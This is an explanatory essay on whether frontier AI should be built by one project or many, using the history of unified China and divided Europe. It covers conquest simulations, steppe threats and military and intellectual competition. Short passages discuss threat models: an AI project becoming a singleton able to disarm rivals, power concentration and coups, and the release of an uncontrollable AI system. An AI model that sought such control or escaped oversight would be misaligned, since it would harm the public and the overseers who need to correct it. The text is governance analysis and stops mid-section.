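# One Frontier AI Project or Many, Judged by the History of Empire in China and Europe

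## What is being compared, and why would anyone look to empires?

There are two broad ways to organise the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. One organisation, perhaps acting on behalf of several countries, could hold the sole legal right to train it. Or several organisations could compete, as they do now, under light or heavy regulation. The choice matters because many researchers expect AI to become capable enough to shift the balance of power between states, and between rulers and the people they rule.

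Nobody has tried a worldwide monopoly on a technology like AI, so some writers on AI turn to older precedents. One is the contrast between China, which successive dynasties reunited after each collapse, and Europe, which no one reunited after Rome fell. Many historians and economists think Europe's division encouraged competition, invention and dissent. If they are right and the lesson carries over to AI, a single project looks like a mistake, but neither condition is easy to establish.

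### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. That work begins with pre-training, a long and very expensive run in which a large neural network learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Further training turns the result into a usable product. The finished model is a file of numbers called weights, so anyone who steals a copy of the file has the model. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

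Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some writers use a stricter definition. In *An international project to develop AGI*, a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill reserves the term for AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, and more cheaply.

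A project is centralised if only one organisation is allowed to train the most capable models, regardless of who sells the results. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes a version in which the central body does only the pre-training and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with private companies that adapt them and compete for customers. A world is multipolar if several developers or powers have comparable strength, and unipolar if one is dominant.

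The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a tyranny or a democratic world government. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how an AI project might become a singleton. The project's governing board would decide what its AGI is aligned to. If that AGI sped up AI research enough, the project could pull far enough ahead to disarm its rivals or stop them from building anything similar. MacAskill and Hadshar do not know how fast or how concentrated this progress would be, and they also list outcomes in which competitors soon catch up.

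Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or rulers become so secure that they persist for a very long time. A singleton makes lock-in easier because nobody outside it can force a change, but one with elections and term limits might avoid it.

### Who builds frontier AI at the end of 2026

A few American companies lead AI development, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had fallen from third in a July ranking to ninth, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, with Google DeepMind among the leaders at the end of 2025. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period,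 with a range of four to 14.

US government testers have reached similar estimates. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that model, released in June, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

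The gap may now be widening. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months, but expects each one to take at least a year if the US cuts off its access to data centres abroad.

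### Two empires and what followed them

Two thousand years ago, Rome ruled the lands around the Mediterranean, and the Han dynasty ruled most of what is now eastern China. The two empires were similar in size, and each governed some fifty million people or more through an emperor, an army, taxes and officials.

Both empires broke up. The Han dynasty ended in 220 CE and China split into three kingdoms. The Jin dynasty reunited them in 280 but lost the north within four decades, and rival courts then divided the country for more than 250 years. The last Roman emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. Germanic kings took over the western provinces, while the eastern half of the empire survived, ruled from Constantinople.

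The histories of Europe and China diverge in the sixth century. The eastern Roman emperor Justinian's armies retook Italy, North Africa and part of Spain, but within a few years of his death Lombard invaders held much of Italy. In China, the Sui dynasty conquered the south in 589 and ruled the whole country. The Sui lasted only until 618, but the Tang dynasty inherited a united empire, and after later collapses the Song, Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties reunited most or all of it.

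Nobody did the same in Europe. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome*, estimates that Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's people, and that no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. He examines seven occasions, from Justinian to Napoleon, when someone might have rebuilt an empire on that scale, and concludes that a small change in events was unlikely to have made any of them succeed. He attributes the difference from China largely to geography, above all western Europe's distance from the steppe.

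### The argument from history

Scheidel's larger claim is that the Great Divergence, the process by which western Europe became far richer than China and the rest of Eurasia, could not have happened if a Roman-style empire had returned. In Stanford University's *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, he told an interviewer that empires kept the peace but tended to stifle experiment and dissent by protecting the status quo. The same reasoning can be extended to AI.

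1. Where no ruler can command all the others, rulers compete for revenue, soldiers and skilled people.
2. Their subjects gain exit, the ability to leave one authority for another. A thinker whom one court bans can look for a patron or a printer across the border.
3. Competition rewards rulers who take up useful inventions, and exit keeps unpopular ideas alive long enough for somebody to test them.
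4. An empire that covers the whole region removes both. A bad decision at the centre applies everywhere, and a ruler with no rival to fear has most to gain from keeping things as they are.
5. A centralised AI project would resemble such an empire. Its researchers would have no competitor to join, its customers would have no other supplier, and few independent experts could check its work.
6. The project would therefore stagnate, or entrench the people who run it, or both.

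Scholars can test the claims about competition and exit against the historical record, but historical research can't settle whether the analogy between an empire and an AI project holds. The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the history, though. Forethought reaches much the same worries without mentioning empires. It argues that a single project would face fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose malpractice, and could more easily keep its best systems to itself, which would make a coup easier.

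Stagnation and entrenchment also need separate treatment. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety may see a slow project as a reason to centralise, whereas few people defend entrenchment.

The logic also has a gap, because Scheidel presents the absence of empire as a necessary condition for Europe's later growth, which is a weaker claim than that division produces growth. Europe was divided for more than a thousand years between the fall of Rome in the west and the Industrial Revolution.

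### The argument for a single project

Opponents can cite the same history. Scheidel himself describes post-Roman Europe as violently competitive, with frequent conflict up to the Second World War. Rival states built armies because their neighbours did, and the people who died in the resulting wars got nothing from the prosperity that came later. On this view, rivalry always does harm, and whether the benefits justify that harm depends on the technology.

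If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of taking some step, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5 per cent, five actors raise that probability from 5 per cent to about 23 per cent. Having five actors instead of one is a great advantage if the step is backing a good idea that most rulers would refuse and that others can copy once it works, but it more than quadruples the danger if the step is releasing an AI system that nobody can control.

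The sum holds *p* fixed, but competition probably changes it. Developers may race, cutting back on safety to stay ahead of a rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their effort between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms in the model race towards AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Consolidation improves welfare in some of the cases they study, but so do other policies, including resource limits and ways for firms to commit themselves to caution. Competition can also lower *p*. Forethought points out that rivals have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research, if only to look more responsible.

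MacAskill gives the positive case for a monopoly. A project with no close competitor could slow down at the most dangerous stage, and he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. It could hold back the uses of AI with the most military value while speeding up others, and its weights would be easier to protect from theft.

The two sides differ most over whether mistakes stay local. When a European king ruined his treasury or drove out his best craftsmen, his neighbours survived and often profited. Competitors can learn from each other's failures in this way as long as no single failure destroys the rest. Advocates of a single project fear that an AI failure would, because the harm from an uncontrolled system or a stolen weapon design would not stop at the border of the country that made it. Their opponents reply that a single project can also make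 an irreversible mistake, by handing permanent power to the wrong people, and that no rival would be left to resist them.

The few people who study the question closely have not settled on either side. Forethought calls it very unclear whether centralising western development would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. MacAskill, writing for the same organisation, tentatively favours an international project with at least a short-term monopoly, though he has grown more hesitant since he first drafted the idea. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Forethought is judging a single western project that works closely with the US government, while MacAskill has in mind one that several governments oversee.

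### Developers, states and rule-makers

"One or many?" can refer to the number of developers, the number of states that control them, or the number of rule-makers. Developers are organisations that train frontier models. A state controls a developer if it could take command of it when it chose. Rule-makers are the bodies whose rules on training and release developers must obey. Debates about centralisation often fail to distinguish these three numbers, although each can change without the others.

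| Arrangement | Developers | States in control | Rule-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Several | Chiefly two, the US and China | Each state separately |
| One western project | One in the West, others in China | Chiefly two | Each state separately |
| International project on MacAskill's plan | One project, which may hire several companies | A coalition | The members, under a treaty |
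| Rivals under a common licensing body | Several | Any number | One for the most important decisions |

A merger of all western developers would therefore not end the rivalry between the US and China, and might sharpen it. The licensing arrangement in the last row addresses part of the worry about racing without creating a monopoly. Forethought suggests that rival projects might need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. MacAskill likewise distinguishes an international project from an international standards agency, which would set rules but not build AI itself.

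A state can also constrain developers it does not control. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences where Chinese companies would get large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model into 2027, even though Z.ai answers to Beijing.

The history of empire is mainly evidence about the number of states. Imperial China had one government but many competing merchants and workshops, while medieval western Europe had many governments and one Church whose rulings applied across their borders. An argument that begins with Rome and the Han therefore bears most directly on how many states should control frontier AI. Applying it to the number of companies requires a further analogy.

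By that measure, AI development today resembles divided Europe less than the list of competing companies suggests. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposes a joint project for mid-sized powers, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Computing capacity differs from population, and private companies own much of it, but 75 per cent is much closer to Rome's share of Europe's people than to the 20 per cent that no later European power surpassed.

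## Why did Europe stay divided while China kept reuniting?

Europe stayed divided for some fifteen centuries. How far that history applies to AI depends on why the division lasted, because some of the possible causes could also operate among AI developers and others could not. Mountains have no obvious counterpart in the AI industry, but alliances against the strongest competitor might. Historians and economists have proposed causes of both kinds, and some of them think China's unity is stranger than Europe's division.

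### The two records

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) compares two regions of similar size. China proper, the farming country between the Great Wall and the southern rainforests, covers 2.8 million square kilometres. Western Europe, defined as the land west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, covers slightly more than 2.5 million. A single authority ruled China proper for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800, or 56 per cent of the period. Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 by 1300. These counts leave out many small territories. The Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation centred on Germany, may alone have contained as many as a thousand sovereign states.

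How long China was united depends on what counts as unity. The political scientist Victoria Hui counts China as united only when one government held all the territory that the Qin, China's first imperial dynasty, held in 214 BCE. Scheidel (2007), in *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, reports that China met that standard for 936 of 2,220 years, or 42 per cent. By his equivalent measure, the lands that Rome ruled in 14 CE were united about 18 per cent of the time, and never in the past sixteen centuries. If the standard is only that one power dominated its neighbours, Scheidel finds that East Asia met it for 68 per cent of the years from 220 BCE to 1875, while Europe had a balance between several powers 98 per cent of the time.

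China was divided for much of its history, and for more than half of it by Hui's count. It differed from Europe in what followed each collapse. Its periods of division became shorter over time, whereas later attempts to unify Europe didn't last as long as earlier ones.

### Mountains and farmland

The best-known explanation, called the fractured-land hypothesis, comes from the geographer Jared Diamond. He argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that high mountains, dense forests and a jagged coastline divided Europe into natural compartments. But the economic historian Philip Hoffman pointed out that China is more mountainous than Europe. More than 33 per cent of China proper lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

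Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, reply that the position of the mountains matters more than their extent. The Alps and the Pyrenees cut Italy and Spain off from France. China's highest ground is mostly in the south and west, leaving a large fertile plain around the Yellow River unbroken. They built a simulation of how states grow to test whether this difference is large enough to matter.

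1. The researchers divide the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, which is about a day's walk. China proper has 1,415 of them and western Europe 1,285. In 1000 BCE, when the simulation begins, every hexagon is a separate state.
2. In each five-year period a hexagon may come into conflict with one of its neighbours. The odds rise in proportion to the food its land could grow, because rich land is worth taking. Fertile neighbours are also the likeliest opponents.
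3. If the two hexagons belong to different states, those states go to war. The one with more farm output in total is likelier to win, but rugged, very hot or very cold ground raises the chance that neither does.
4. The winner takes the disputed hexagon and adds its output to its own. The loser keeps the rest of its territory.
5. Hexagons on a state's border can break away. This is likelier where the terrain is difficult and where the state has a long border to watch.
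6. The process runs for 500 periods, which brings it to 1500 CE. Because luck decides many of the wars, the researchers repeat the whole history 30 times.

States can also fight across up to about 330 kilometres of sea, but these wars start less often, and a state can use only a third of the resources it holds on the other side.

The rule for deciding a war, which economists call a contest function, is short. If a state with total output *A* fights a state with total output *B*, its chance of winning is

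*A* / [(*A* + *B*) × (1 + *w*)]

where *w* is the obstacle weight of the more difficult of the two hexagons. Suppose the outputs are 10 and 5 and the weight is 2, the value the researchers give to ground at the 90th percentile of ruggedness. The stronger state wins with a probability of 10 / (15 × 3), or 22 per cent, and the weaker state with a probability of 11 per cent. The remaining 67 per cent is the chance that nobody conquers anything. On flat, temperate land the weight is zero, so one side always wins, and the chances are 67 and 33 per cent.

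The stronger state is twice as likely to win in either case. Mountains don't help the weaker side win, but they slow the stronger state's growth. Each conquest adds to a state's output and improves its odds in the next war, so on a large fertile plain with few obstacles, one state soon outgrows the rest.

The researchers measure unity with a Herfindahl index, the sum of each state's squared share of a region's hexagons, which equals 1 when one state holds the whole region. In the simulations, China's index passes 0.5 after about 300 periods, around 500 CE. By the end it is close to 1, while Europe's is still only about 0.2, the same as if five equal states divided the region. The real China united earlier, when the Qin conquered their last rival in 221 BCE. The researchers answer that early emperors had little control over much of the south, and that Yunnan, in the far south-west, did not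 come under Chinese government until 1276.

They then removed parts of the geography to see which of them mattered.

| Version of the simulation | Result by 1500 CE |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles and real farmland | China unites, Europe stays divided |
| Real obstacles, equally fertile land everywhere | Nearly the same |
| No obstacles, real farmland | China unites first, Europe a few centuries later |
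| No obstacles, equally fertile land everywhere | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

China unites before Europe in every version except the last. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that either obstacles or the distribution of good farmland can account for the contrast between the two regions. Either can explain why China united first, but farmland explains Europe's lasting division less well. Europe stays divided until 1500 only in the version with obstacles. Without them, an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquers the west.

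The model does not reproduce the Roman Empire well. Making the Mediterranean more fertile, as the climate of the time did, produces only slightly larger states there, and giving the Romans a military advantage does not produce anything like their empire either. The two changes together produce larger Mediterranean empires, but these seldom spread north of the Alps. The researchers infer that Rome was a lucky exception. The model also fails to produce the Mongol Empire. Its basic version puts empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, where none had arisen by 1500, and several large, lasting states in sub-Saharan Africa, where the researchers count only Ethiopia as one. Adjusting for tropical disease, Africa's later start and the slow spread of maize brings the results closer to history. Because the researchers made these adjustments after seeing where the model went wrong, the improved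 fit is weaker evidence for the model than its original result for Europe and China.

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, raises a more damaging objection in *The Great Escape* (2020), about where the simulated Chinese empires began. In the first version of the study, only one of 49 starting points lay near Xi'an, in the north-west, although more of China's real unifications began there than anywhere else. Mountains separate Xi'an from the eastern plain, and some Chinese historians think they gave its rulers a safe base from which to expand, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis implies. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues revised the study in 2022, the area around Xi'an appeared among the starting points, but only after they added early-farmed loess soils and the influence of the steppe.

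### The threat from the steppe

The steppe is the belt of grassland that runs from Manchuria to the lower Danube. Its nomads raised many horses, and every grown man could ride and shoot. They had no towns for an enemy to capture, so after a defeat they could withdraw into the grassland and return another year. Turchin argues that farming societies along this frontier had to combine into large states to survive, and that nomads responded by forming larger confederations to extort food and goods from these states more effectively. Empires therefore formed in pairs, one on each side of the frontier. States of more than a million square kilometres appeared often near the steppe and less often farther away.

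Ko and colleagues add that the direction of a threat matters as well as its size. In their model, a continent is a line with people spread evenly along it, ruled by either one government or two. Invaders can attack from one end or both. An army is strongest at its capital, loses strength with the square of the distance it travels, and costs more per unit of strength as it grows. Rulers want to keep as much revenue as they can, but face revolution if they leave too many people unprotected.

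If a severe threat comes from only one end of a continent split between two states, the state on that frontier has to pay for defence from half the continent's revenue while also guarding against its neighbour. An empire could field the same army and pay for it from the whole continent's revenue. As the threat grows, the frontier state runs out of money before an empire would, so a one-sided threat favours pooling revenue in one empire.

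When a continent faces moderate threats at both ends, two states can defend it more cheaply than one empire, because armies weaken with distance from their capital. Suppose the continent is one unit long, defenders need a strength of 1 at each frontier, and an army loses strength equal to 16 times the square of its distance from the capital. An empire ruling from the middle is half a unit from each end, so it needs an army of strength 1 + 16 × ¼, which is 5. Two states with capitals a quarter of a unit from their own frontiers need armies of strength 2 each. If cost is the square of strength, the empire pays 25 and the two states together pay 8, leaving aside whatever they spend on fighting each other.

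China resembles the one-sided case. All the major invasions before 1800 came from the north, while sea, mountains and rainforest protected it in other directions. Even Guangzhou, on the south coast, is almost as near the steppe as Vienna, the easternmost large city of western Europe. The model also implies that an empire facing one dangerous frontier should put its capital near it, even if most people live elsewhere. Chang'an (now Xi'an) and Beijing, both near the northern frontier, served as capital for more than 80 per cent of the years of unified rule. Under the Han, only about 4 per cent of the population lived in the region around Chang'an.

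Ko and colleagues tested the Chinese half of their theory against records of nomadic attacks from 220 BCE to 1839. The attacks averaged 2.5 per decade. In their basic estimate, one extra attack lowers the chance that China is united by 1.2 percentage points in the same decade, because an attack can bring down a government. It then raises that chance by about 2 points in the next decade. A united China tended to stay united, so the small net gain grows to 6.3 points over time. A second method, which allows for the possibility that nomads chose to attack when China was weak, puts the long-run gain at 8.3 points. When the researchers used droughts and floods to isolate attacks driven by the weather, the estimate rose to 20.4 points, but they warn against relying on it because bad weather could have affected China's unity in other ways.

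These estimates compare one period of Chinese history with another, so they can't establish that the steppe explains the difference from Europe. Counts of European states exist only at 100-year intervals. The closest European test is the rise of the Ottoman Empire, which threatened Europe from the south-east after 1400. While the threat lasted, states in eastern Europe fought one another less and some merged into larger ones, as the theory predicts.

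The theory also doesn't explain why the number of states kept rising in the later Middle Ages, even though Viking and Muslim attacks on western Europe subsided after the eleventh century. Ko and colleagues accept that there must have been another cause by then. They suggest that the early invasions had left room for independent cities and a powerful Church, both of which later stood in the way of any emperor.

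### Scheidel's account

Walter Scheidel explains Europe's division through both geography and politics. He argues in *Excerpts from Escape from Rome* that the steppe would reach Vienna without the Carpathians, and might stretch farther west without the Alps. Mounted warriors could then have pushed Europe towards one empire after another. He told Stanford University that Europe's geography "nudged" it towards division but did not determine the outcome.

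The political explanation begins with the Roman tax system, which gradually disappeared after Germanic warriors took over Rome's western provinces and gained their own land to live on. Without taxes, kings could not pay for large armies, so they had to bargain for the support of nobles who controlled their own land and men. In China, each new dynasty could revive the land tax and use it to pay for soldiers and officials. Scheidel thinks a second Rome might have been possible if western Europe's rulers had kept taxation and central government going.

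The Catholic Church preserved a common culture across Europe's borders, but it also played kings off against one another. According to *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama, 2021), a review of Scheidel's book, Scheidel doesn't attribute this to Christianity itself, because the Orthodox Church accommodated imperial rule in Byzantium and Russia, where rulers were strong. The Catholic Church could obstruct kings in the west because they were too weak to control it.

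Scheidel tests moments when an empire might have returned to Europe, allowing only a "minimal rewrite" of events, such as a different decision or a battle that went the other way. If such a small change could have produced a lasting empire, Europe's division owed a lot to chance.

He applies the same test to Rome's rise and finds that it would have been hard to stop from the third century BCE onwards. Rome had a combination of advantages that no later power had. It grew up on the edge of the ancient world, where its neighbours were weak, and it won control of the Mediterranean before many rivals had navies. It also had a much larger share of its people under arms than was normal for farming societies. Koyama calculates that the share was about 5.3 per cent in 225 BCE, when the norm was below 1 per cent.

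Justinian's reconquest was perhaps the best chance to rebuild the Roman Empire, but plague and new invasions followed almost at once, and he never had the manpower that had let the Republic hold western Europe. To succeed, he would have needed another army, several fewer enemies and no plague.

Charlemagne, the Frankish king who took the title of emperor in 800, ruled France, much of Italy and central Europe, and part of Spain. His grandsons divided the empire in 843. His successors faced Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Muslim forces from the south, which fits the theory about threats from several directions. These rulers also lacked a tax system that could pay for a response.

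The Mongols reached Poland and Hungary in 1241 and could defeat any European army in the field. But each of their soldiers needed about ten horses, and central and western Europe did not have the pasture to feed the horses. Koyama thinks a complete Mongol victory would probably have left the unconquered part of Europe more divided than before.

In the sixteenth century the Habsburg emperor Charles V held Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy. He had inherited most of these lands through generations of well-chosen marriages, and governed each separately. He fought the Ottomans, France and Germany's Protestant princes without decisively defeating any of them, and when he gave up power he split his territories between his son and his brother. Napoleon came closer than Charles to conquering the continent, but by then the other powers were used to joining forces against anyone who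 threatened to dominate them, and a series of coalitions eventually defeated him.

The Habsburg case is the most open to dispute. A reviewer for Reason thinks Spain's failure to defeat the Dutch rebels depended heavily on chance, and that a dominant Habsburg power would have been as stifling as an empire. Turchin admires the book but objects to its method, because he thinks nobody can reliably say what a change in the past would have led to without an explicit mathematical model of the forces involved. Scheidel bases his judgments on detailed knowledge of each case, but another historian with the same knowledge could reach different ones.

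The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Mark Koyama co-wrote both models and reviewed Scheidel's book, and Scheidel's pages on the steppe rely heavily on work by Turchin and his colleagues. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

### How division reinforced itself

In Scheidel's list of failed attempts to build a European empire, later attempts faced more obstacles. According to Koyama, a would-be emperor well into the Middle Ages had to conquer most of the continent, build a tax system from nothing, break the local nobles, crush the independent cities and subdue the Church. All these obstacles had emerged or grown stronger because there was no emperor to prevent it.

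Because medieval kings were weak, they had to bargain with their nobles, and they set up assemblies to do so. Over time, these arrangements made the kings more secure and better able to raise money. By the time a king had enough money to conquer Europe, several of his neighbours had enough to resist him. Gunpowder didn't change this. The reviewer for Reason notes that several powers adopted the new weapons at about the same time, so none gained a decisive lead.

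Alliances also helped keep Europe divided. A European state that felt threatened by the strongest power could usually find others of similar size to join it, which international relations scholars call balancing. In China, weaker states had less to gain from this. After the Han dynasty fell, the southern kingdoms of Wu and Shu allied against Wei, which held the northern plain. The two kingdoms held out until Wei had recovered enough to use the plain's resources, but after that they had little chance. When resistance looks hopeless, joining the strongest side is safer, and each state that does so makes resistance harder for the rest. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that alliances would widen the gap between their simulated China and Europe. They could not test this because giving the simulated states even simple strategies would have required too much computing power.

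Unity also reinforced itself. Successive Chinese dynasties developed examinations for choosing officials, which weakened the great aristocratic families and tied ambitious men to the central government. Ko and colleagues cite this as a likely reason why China's periods of division became shorter after about 1000, which their own theory does not explain.

If division reinforced itself in this way, geography only had to prevent Europe's reunion for the first few centuries, not all fifteen. By then nobles, cities and the Church were strong enough to prevent it themselves. The early centuries would therefore matter far more than the later ones, and chance could have played a larger role, since an accident at the start could have had lasting effects.

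### Was China bound to unite?

Scheidel treats Europe as the anomaly because regions that had once supported a very large empire, such as the Middle East and India, usually supported another, but Europe did not. Turchin argues instead that China's early and persistent unity needs explaining. He finds western Europe ordinary when compared with other regions far from the steppe, such as South-East Asia and southern India, where large empires did not keep returning either. Both think distance from the steppe mattered more than mountains and coastlines, so they largely agree about the cause and differ mainly over which regions to compare Europe with.

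Hui doubts that geography settled the matter in either place. She rejects the idea that China was "destined to have authoritarian rule under a unified empire", and regards Europe's division as highly contingent too. Her main evidence is the Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BCE, when several Chinese kingdoms fought and made alliances much as European states later did. Qin won after introducing conscription, large irrigation works and land registration. Its rivals attempted similar reforms, so on this view a different kingdom might have won, or none.

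The map gives Hui's argument some support. Scheidel himself observed in 2007 that one might have expected the west to be easier to unite. The Mediterranean gave Rome a sheltered sea at its centre, with several major rivers running towards it. China's great rivers all flow east, with mountains between their valleys, and no major canal system connected them until the sixth century CE. The two regions also followed similar paths until that century, even though their terrain had always differed. Scholars could easily have found geographical reasons for the opposite outcome, in which Rome reunited and China stayed divided.

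The simulations partly answer this, because they fix the rules in advance and let chance decide the wars, and China still unites every time. But the simulated states have no reforming ministers and make no treaties, which Hui thinks decided the outcome. Scheidel looked for small changes that might have united Europe after Rome, but Koyama notes that no one has yet written a full study of whether China could have stayed divided.

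Whatever explains the difference between China and Europe, two and a half centuries of fierce competition and shifting alliances did not preserve the Warring States. Lü Buwei, a chancellor of Qin near the end of the period, wondered why the thousands of states in ancient times had dwindled to a handful. Soon after his death, Qin conquered the other six states.

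## Did political division make Europe more inventive?

Rivalry among China's Warring States ended when one emperor united them, but Europe's states remained rivals, and many scholars credit that rivalry with the inventions that eventually made western Europe rich. Some stress that an inventor could take a rejected plan to another ruler. Others point to governments that had to match their neighbours' weapons, or to scholars who competed for readers across the continent. These processes depend on different conditions, so evidence for one does little to support the others. Whether more invention is desirable is a separate question, especially for a technology as dangerous as AI may be.

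### Columbus and the Ming fleets

*How to Organize a Rich and Successful Group* (Diamond, 2000) compares two decisions about ships. From 1405 the Ming court sent seven fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as Arabia and East Africa. The fleets had hundreds of ships, far larger than any Columbus sailed. In the 1430s a court faction opposed to the navy won the emperor's support, and he stopped the voyages and had the shipyards dismantled. Because he ruled all of China, there was no other Chinese state to continue the voyages.

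Columbus could ask several European rulers for support. According to Diamond, he met refusals in Italy, France and Portugal and from two Spanish dukes. The king and queen of Spain also refused him at first, but gave him three small ships when he asked again. After his voyage, eleven European countries were soon competing for colonies.

The Ming court halted Zheng He's voyages in 1424, but a later emperor revived them for one last expedition, so a single court could change its mind, as Spain's did over Columbus. Columbus's critics were also right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and he survived because he reached America first.

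The advantage of having many patrons depends on how independently they judge. If each of seven courts has a 10 per cent chance of backing a proposal and decides independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. If all seven rely on the same experts and always give the same answer, the chance is still 10 per cent. Europe's court geographers had read many of the same books, so the benefit lay between these extremes.

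Scheidel gives competition a larger role. According to Koyama, he sees both the start and the end of the Ming voyages as the kind of decision a monopolist makes. The court spent a fortune on prestige, gained nothing material from it, and stopped when its preferences changed. European rulers had a stronger reason to persist, since a rival could take whatever they left. They could also draw on the shipbuilders and sailors of Genoa and other trading cities, which owed their independence to the absence of an empire. Rome, by contrast, used its professional navy to patrol waters it already controlled.

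### Keeping up with the neighbours

A ruler who rejects a useful invention may regret it when a neighbour adopts it. Diamond illustrates this by comparing Japan with Europe. Portuguese travellers brought the first guns to Japan around 1543, and by 1600 Japan had the best guns in the world. Over the next century, its rulers restricted production to fewer and fewer workshops. Diamond argues that a European prince who banned guns would have had to reverse the ban or risk conquest by a neighbour.

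Japanese lords still kept arsenals in the 1840s, and farmers used guns against wild animals, so Diamond exaggerates in saying that Japan had no guns left by then. But the timing supports his general point. Guns improved quickly while Japanese warlords were fighting one another, and their development slowed after the Tokugawa family defeated its rivals and closed most of the country to foreigners.

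Researchers can now study this pressure across all of Europe. An essay in Works in Progress, a magazine about economic and scientific progress, describes research using a historical atlas with ten maps for every year from 1000 to 2002. The researchers use the maps to follow each piece of territory as it passed from one state to another. They compare this process to creative destruction, in which better firms drive out worse ones. However, conquest favors whatever helps a state win wars, which may not be useful in peacetime.

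Philip Hoffman gives the most precise account of military competition. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he models war as a tournament, a contest in which rivals spend heavily on a prize that only the winner receives. The basic model has two rulers.

1. Each ruler decides whether to fight for a prize worth *P*. Entering the contest has a fixed cost, such as setting up an army and the means to pay for it.
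2. A ruler who enters chooses how much military force to buy. His chance of winning equals his share of the total force on both sides.
3. A unit of force costs one ruler *c*₁ and the other *c*₂. These costs include the political difficulty of raising taxes.

If both enter and *c*₂ is the higher cost, the disadvantaged ruler can expect to gain

*P* × [*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)]²

before he pays the cost of entering. If the two costs are equal, this comes to a quarter of the prize. If his cost is three times his rival's, it falls to a sixteenth. Suppose that entering costs a tenth of the prize. Equal rulers will both fight, and together they will spend half the value of the prize on force. The ruler with triple costs will stay out, leaving his rival little reason to spend anything.

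In the model, this spending leads to invention because armies and gunmakers learn by doing. Larger budgets give them more chances to discover improvements. A power that nobody dares to fight makes fewer such discoveries, even if it is very rich.

Hoffman sets four conditions for steady progress in gunpowder weapons. Rulers must fight often, be able to raise large sums for war, spend the money on guns rather than older weapons, and be able to copy advances from one another, even from enemies. He argues that only western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. China's emperors taxed lightly and often had no neighbor of equal power. Their most dangerous enemies were nomads, against whom early guns were less useful than mounted archers.

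According to Koyama, the historian Tonio Andrade doubts that the contrast was so sharp, because China was often divided and at war until the Qing dynasty established a long peace in 1683. Andrade agrees that competition between states drives military invention, but he doubts that Europe's competing states explain differences in military technology before that date. His evidence supports Hoffman's mechanism but weakens it as an explanation of any early European lead.

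The tournament explains conquest better than it explains industrialisation. Some military skills did transfer to industry. John Wilkinson's work on boring cannon, for instance, helped him make accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. Ko and colleagues report a less direct link proposed by the economic historians Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong, who argue that frequent war favoured manufacturing in towns, where producers used more capital. On their account, war could encourage better machines even if no ruler wanted them.

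### The market for ideas

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, focuses on scholars rather than soldiers. He uses the term "market for ideas" to describe how thinkers competed to persuade a common audience across borders. The main reward was a reputation among other scholars, which could lead to a post at a court or university. Rulers wanted famous scholars, and in a column for VoxEU, Mokyr describes them as competing for the most productive intellectuals and craftsmen.

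This market needed both political division and a shared learned culture. Because Europe was divided, a thinker in trouble could move to another state. People there could still read his work, because educated Europeans wrote in Latin, exchanged letters and bought one another's printed books. They called their network the Republic of Letters.

Political division and cultural unity would each have been much less useful alone. A scholar in a divided continent with no common language would have had a small local audience and few people to correct his mistakes. In a culturally united empire he would have had a large audience, but a single government could have silenced him everywhere. In *Divided into progress!*, a set of slides for a 2026 conference, Cabello expresses Mokyr's condition as Europe having an intellectual community larger than its political units.

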